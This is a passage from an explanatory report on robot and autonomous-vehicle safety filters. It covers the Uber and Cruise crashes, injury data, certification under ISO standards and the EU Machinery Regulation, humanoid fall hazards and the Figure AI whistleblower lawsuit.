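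The suppressed braking therefore probably made the crash worse, but the car missed its chance to stop gently because the prediction was wrong. A barrier filter that relied on the same prediction would not have intervened until 1.2 seconds before impact. A filter based on reachable sets could have acted earlier, because it would have allowed for the object moving into the car's lane, however the software had classified it. But it would also slow the car for many people standing near the kerb, which engineers who had already suppressed the brakes to avoid false alarms might not have accepted.

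After the crash, Uber made three changes that required no new theory of safe control. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not prevent a collision. It also left Volvo's emergency braking enabled while its own software was driving.

### Changing a safety setting in software

Bridging a gate switch leaves evidence that an inspector can find, such as a piece of wire or a spare magnet. Someone can defeat a speed limit stored in software by changing a number, and the robot may look the same afterward. On a networked robot, that person may be a technician in a hurry or a remote intruder. This is why ISO 10218:2025 requires a cybersecurity risk assessment.

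A proven safety filter would enforce an altered limit too. Injury records are unlikely to show how often people alter settings, because neither Layne's categories nor those of Suresh and colleagues include altered settings, and a two-sentence description of a claim would seldom include them.

### How many injuries a filter could have prevented

Layne's figures can support opposite conclusions about whether better control algorithms would have prevented the deaths. At least 59% of the deaths involved maintenance, and people doing maintenance have often gone past the safeguards, which suggests that better algorithms would have made little difference. But in 78% of the deaths the robot was moving under its own power when it hit the victim, and filters are designed to control that motion. With sensors covering the whole cell, a filter could in principle have stopped many of those robots.

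The two conclusions are compatible if the robots had no constraint covering people inside the cell. Their designers relied on the fence to keep everyone out, so once someone was inside, the robot continued its programme. Most of these deaths are therefore better evidence for missing constraints than for badly enforced ones. Either a filter or lockout could have supplied the missing constraint, but lockout does not depend on a sensor detecting a person crouching behind a moulding machine. Layne recommends guarding and complete power shutdown for traditional industrial robots.

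For less serious injuries, the Ohio claims give a rough upper limit on the share a filter could prevent. A filter is most likely to prevent an object from striking a worker or a machine from catching or crushing one. These two kinds of contact account for 41% of the claims, though some of the objects were presumably falling parts or tools. Overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, accounts for 21%, and falls, slips and trips for 11%. The last two categories make up 57% of the total cost, although a few very expensive claims have a large effect on that figure. In at least 19% of the claims the robot had no power, so no controller could have moved it.

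However, these proportions may not apply to robots that work among people. Layne writes that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. If a fence keeps people out during normal operation, nearly all the victims will be people who went in to fix or clean something. The large share of maintenance deaths is partly a result of the fence and would change without it.

Removing the fence also greatly increases the time people spend within the robot's reach. Suppose a technician spends ten minutes a week inside a fenced cell, while a worker at an unfenced bench spends 40 hours a week beside a robot arm. The bench worker is exposed for 240 times as long, so even if each hour at the bench were 100 times safer than an hour in the cell, she would be injured 2.4 times as often. Her safety during those hours would depend mainly on whether the arm's speed limits or safety filter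 worked.

Mobile robots already share spaces with people, and they caused 30% of the severe accidents that Sanders and colleagues found. Some of these may be failures of collision avoidance, but the forklift death shows that a mobile robot can also kill someone its sensors were never meant to detect. Sanders and colleagues call for more structured and detailed accident reports, which could help to tell these two kinds of accident apart.

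Robots with safety filters could supply some of the missing data. The computer that runs a filter can record how long a person is within reach, how often the filter intervenes and how often somebody switches it off. If manufacturers published these records, researchers could calculate injuries per hour of exposure and count near misses without inferring either from a two-sentence claim.

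## Whether a safety filter can be certified, and what to do when stopping is unsafe

A manufacturer may add a safety filter to a robot as an extra, but if the filter is to be the robot's official protection for people, the manufacturer must show that it meets the rules for safety functions. In the European Union, those rules will come from the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, neither a fault in a control system's hardware nor an error in its logic may lead to a hazardous situation, but a barrier theorem assumes that both the hardware and the code work correctly.

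### What a certifier would need

A certifier would first ask for the longest time the filter can take. With one constraint and no input limits, the quadratic program can be solved with a formula, so the computer does the same few steps every time. With several constraints, the solver must determine which ones limit the command. For a seven-joint arm with 16 constraints, there can be 26,333 combinations. One common type of solver tries these one at a time and usually needs only a handful, but that doesn't bound the longest time. Neither does the deep-fryer filter's 2 milliseconds per call, which was an average.

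A deadline works around this problem. The brakes come on if the solver has no answer after 10 milliseconds or if the program has no solution. The drawback is needless stops. At 100 calls a second, a solver that misses its deadline once in a million calls will stop the arm about three times per eight-hour shift.

As in Simplex, the solver doesn't need certification if a separate, certified program checks its output. Checking a command is easier than finding a safe one, because the checker only has to evaluate each barrier inequality once. For seven joints and 16 constraints, that takes 112 multiplications. Two processors can run the check independently and stop the arm if their answers differ.

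The checker still needs a measured state, so the sensor's failure rate must be added to those of the other parts when calculating functional safety. If the checker and the brakes each fail dangerously 10⁻⁷ times an hour and the camera that locates the worker does so 2 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, the total is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. The camera alone limits the system to PL c, however good the other parts are. The total also excludes cases where a working camera fails to recognise a hand.

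Last, someone has to show that the model's assumed ranges hold with the heaviest load and the most worn brakes. The settings also have to stay the same, which would be a big change for a laboratory that retunes its barrier gain every week. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer fixes the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither operators nor the machine may change settings in a way that could be hazardous. The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software, and a log of safety-software versions must cover the five years after each upload.

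None of these requirements rules out a barrier filter. A fixed barrier with a simple checker is probably no harder to certify than some safety controllers already on sale. The sensors and the model are difficult to certify, but they would be just as difficult for any other method that relied on them.

### An uncertified filter above a certified stop

Engineers can avoid most of this work by putting the filter above a certified safety function they would have installed anyway. The filter slows the arm smoothly. If the filter fails, a safety controller with its own sensor stops the arm.

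In the earlier example of speed and separation monitoring, the certified function required a gap of 1.19 m at 1.0 m/s, 0.79 m at 0.5 m/s and 0.46 m when the arm was barely moving. Without a filter, an arm travelling at 1.0 m/s trips the stop as soon as someone comes within 1.19 m, and somebody may then have to restart it. A filter that uses the same distances plus a margin of a few centimetres slows the arm to 0.5 m/s before the gap reaches 0.79 m, so the stop triggers only if the person comes within about half a metre or moves faster than assumed.

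In this arrangement the certified stop protects the person, and the guarantee is the stop's performance level. The barrier theorem may well hold for the filter, but nobody relies on it in the risk assessment, and switching the filter off would not change the legal position.

The compromise limits what the theorists' methods can achieve. Much of the extra speed from Parma and colleagues' barrier came from measuring how fast the person was moving. If the same barrier runs above a standard module, the module will still stop the arm at its usual distance. The barrier can then save some of the time lost in stops and restarts, but a manufacturer would have to certify the barrier and the person-tracking camera as well to get the full increase in speed.

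### Products on the market in 2026

Two companies announced certified systems for fast robots without fences. According to D2P Magazine, Mantis Robotics announced in February 2026 that its MR-1 arm had become the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849. The certificates are for Part 1 of each standard, and the arm carries the CE mark. The magazine also reports the company's claim that the arm has a top speed of 10.6 m/s, six times that of any collaborative arm. *Fenceless MR-1 Robot Sets New Benchmark for Human-Robot Safety* (Leonida, 2026) gives its payload as 5 kg.

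The claims about certification and top speed are separate. Nobody should be within reach of the arm at 10.6 m/s, because a 5 kg payload alone then carries about 280 joules, whereas Califano and colleagues limited their arm to 1 joule. If the arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 50 m/s², both of which are guesses, a person walking towards it needs to be about 3 m away. At an arm speed of 1 m/s, the same assumptions give a distance of 0.6 m. "Fenceless at 10.6 m/s" therefore has to mean that the arm runs fast while people are far away and slows down as they approach. The integrator still has to show that the finished application is safe under Part 2 of ISO 10218.

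The other system is the SR-1 from Sensory Robotics, a 3D sensing system that replaces the fence around a robot. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* reports certification under the American standard UL 1740 and validation to PL d, category 3, with 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. That rate is near the better end of the PL d band and equals one dangerous failure in about 660 years of continuous operation. In the article, the company's chief operating officer calls this kind of certification one of the hardest things to achieve in the industry.

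Neither certificate is evidence for barrier functions or reachable sets, since a performance level does not depend on the mathematics inside the safety function. No maker seems to have announced a certified safety function based on a control barrier function. Certified robots have, however, used the crudest form of reachable set for years. The distance used in speed and separation monitoring is calculated as if a person could go anywhere within 1.6 m/s times the stopping time. As far as public announcements show, the more detailed version, with separate limits for each part of the body, has not been certified.

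### Learned safety components under European law

Part A of the Machinery Regulation's first annex covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as machines that have such systems built in. An outside body must assess everything in Part A, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Ordinary person-detecting devices and safety logic units are in Part B, where manufacturers have a choice of assessment procedures.

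People who advise manufacturers disagree about what "self-evolving" covers. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* gives the example of an industrial algorithm that keeps updating itself in use. If the term covers only such systems, a camera network that engineers trained once and then froze might escape Part A. Cristal Standards (2025) argues in a blog post that a frozen network also counts, because it evolved during training. This broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because a frozen network is just as hard to inspect as one that is still learning. The blog post doesn't settle the question, but a manufacturer who chose the narrow reading would be taking a legal risk.

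Either reading gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety layer. A learned policy that only moves the screws, with a conventional certified stop below it, does not itself ensure a safety function, but the camera that detects hands does if the arm's permitted speed depends on the camera's output.

The regulation also affects filters that adjust themselves while the robot runs. Trakas and colleagues' method starts with a large safety margin and reduces it as evidence accumulates, so the machine would be changing its own safety setting. The regulation forbids this if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer might comply by certifying the smallest margin in advance and preventing the method from going below it. But if the smallest margin is already safe, there is little reason to start with a larger one.

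If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and can operate autonomously, the regulation requires its control system to keep to a defined task and movement space. The system must also record data on its software's safety decisions, and these data must be kept for a year. The records could have supplied the missing figures on how often filters intervene around people, but they are required only to prove conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so researchers are unlikely to see them.

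#### The 2026 amendment

The EU changed the scheme in July 2026, six months before it was due to apply. Machines with AI safety components would otherwise have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, takes machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment does not change Part A, so self-evolving safety components must still be assessed by an outside body from January 2027.

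The intended benefit, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), is that a manufacturer should need one conformity assessment instead of two. Critics worry about the interval before the new requirements arrive, which Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls a "two-year limbo". Manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but the article objects that standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The gap is narrower than "limbo" suggests because, as EUROGIP points out, the regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full. A camera that misses a hand already breaks the rule that a fault must not lead to a hazardous situation. Only the AI-specific rules are missing, such as those on data quality and on monitoring after sale. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery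 Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* adds that a separate request for standards on AI-enabled machinery is planned.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

All these arrangements depend on the robot being safe when its power is cut. This is roughly true of an arm with good brakes, but a two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance.

Suppose a humanoid 1.7 m tall and weighing 60 kg loses power while leaning five degrees and topples like a rigid post. Its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s, and the fall releases about 500 joules. The fall takes about 1.2 seconds, in which time a person can walk 1.9 m. Someone walking towards the robot would therefore have to be more than 3.6 m away (the robot's height plus the distance walked) when the power failed to be sure of staying clear. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, so it would land closer to its feet,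 but it would still be dangerous to anyone within arm's reach.

A standing biped cannot literally meet three of the Machinery Regulation's requirements at once: an emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the machine must be stable enough not to fall over. The regulation does allow exceptions. A machine needs no emergency stop if one would not lessen the risk, and where the state of the art falls short, the manufacturer must come as close to the objective as possible. Manufacturers and assessors will have to debate how close is close enough.

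The regulation also permits a stop that leaves the motors powered, as long as the control system monitors and maintains the stop. A humanoid could stop walking and stand still, but its balance controller would have to keep working. If somebody bumped into the robot, it might need to take a step, possibly towards that person.

#### Controlled collapse

An alternative is to lower the robot before cutting the power. If it crouches until its centre of mass is 0.4 m above the floor, less than half of the original energy is left for the fall. Kneeling or sitting leaves even less. Engineers can also short-circuit the motor windings when the power goes off. The motors then resist being turned, like a door closer, so the legs fold slowly instead of buckling.

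Crouching takes perhaps a second, during which the robot needs a charged battery, working motors and correct balance software. The robot may be stopping because one of these has failed. Passive damping needs none of them, but it can't control the direction of the fall.

The usual form of redundancy doesn't work when cutting the power is unsafe. On an arm, two channels are enough, because if they disagree, either one can cut the power. If two channels disagree on a balancing robot, the robot can't tell which one is right, and it has to keep balancing in the meantime. It would need a third channel to outvote the faulty one, or channels that can reliably detect their own faults. Aircraft flight controls use such arrangements, which are more expensive than two relays in series. The same difficulty arose in the humanoid study that avoids calling its stopping bound certified.

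#### The standard in preparation

No published ISO standard covers this hazard in factories. BSI, the British standards body, describes the gap in the proposal for a new standard. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of robots moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings.

The new standard will be ISO 25785-1. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028. In June 2026, ISO listed the text as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage at which experts can still change almost anything. The German standards institute DIN says a European version has been in preparation since January 2026.

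The draft applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It excludes household humanoids and robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely by remote. A second part will cover complete applications. For about a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation takes effect, manufacturers of factory humanoids will have to argue their case for safe falling without a dedicated standard.

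### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to get a humanoid to market quickly.

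Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, impact tests on Figure's F.02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot gashed a steel refrigerator door. The gash was three quarters of an inch deep according to Robotics and Automation News, but a quarter of an inch according to Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. Gruendel also alleges that the company "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to investors. Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

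No ruling or settlement seems to have been reported since, so these remain one side's claims. Even if the force measurements are correct, they show how much force the robot can exert, not how much its safety functions allow. Many industrial arms could also break a skull, but arms that strong normally work behind a fence or under a certified limit. Figure wants its robots to work in homes, so the allegation about the safety plan is more serious.

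### The Cruise crash

A fallback manoeuvre can also injure someone while working as designed. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report appeared in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

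The Cruise car braked too late to avoid her, ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was supposed to pull over after such a collision to avoid blocking traffic, and it did so with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 mph before it stopped again. One of its side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact to the final stop, but Exponent found that the software did not classify or track her as a pedestrian during that time.

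Pulling over is a reasonable fallback for most minor collisions, since other drivers may run into a car that stops in a traffic lane. A designer could prove that the manoeuvre keeps clear of every vehicle and pedestrian the car is tracking, but that proof would not have protected a woman the software was not tracking. Both the car and the water-plant forklift stopped and then moved again while a person was in a place their sensors or software did not account for.

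In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this one. The change doesn't require better detection of people under the car, but a car that waits for a human to look underneath may be blocking the lane when the ambulance arrives.
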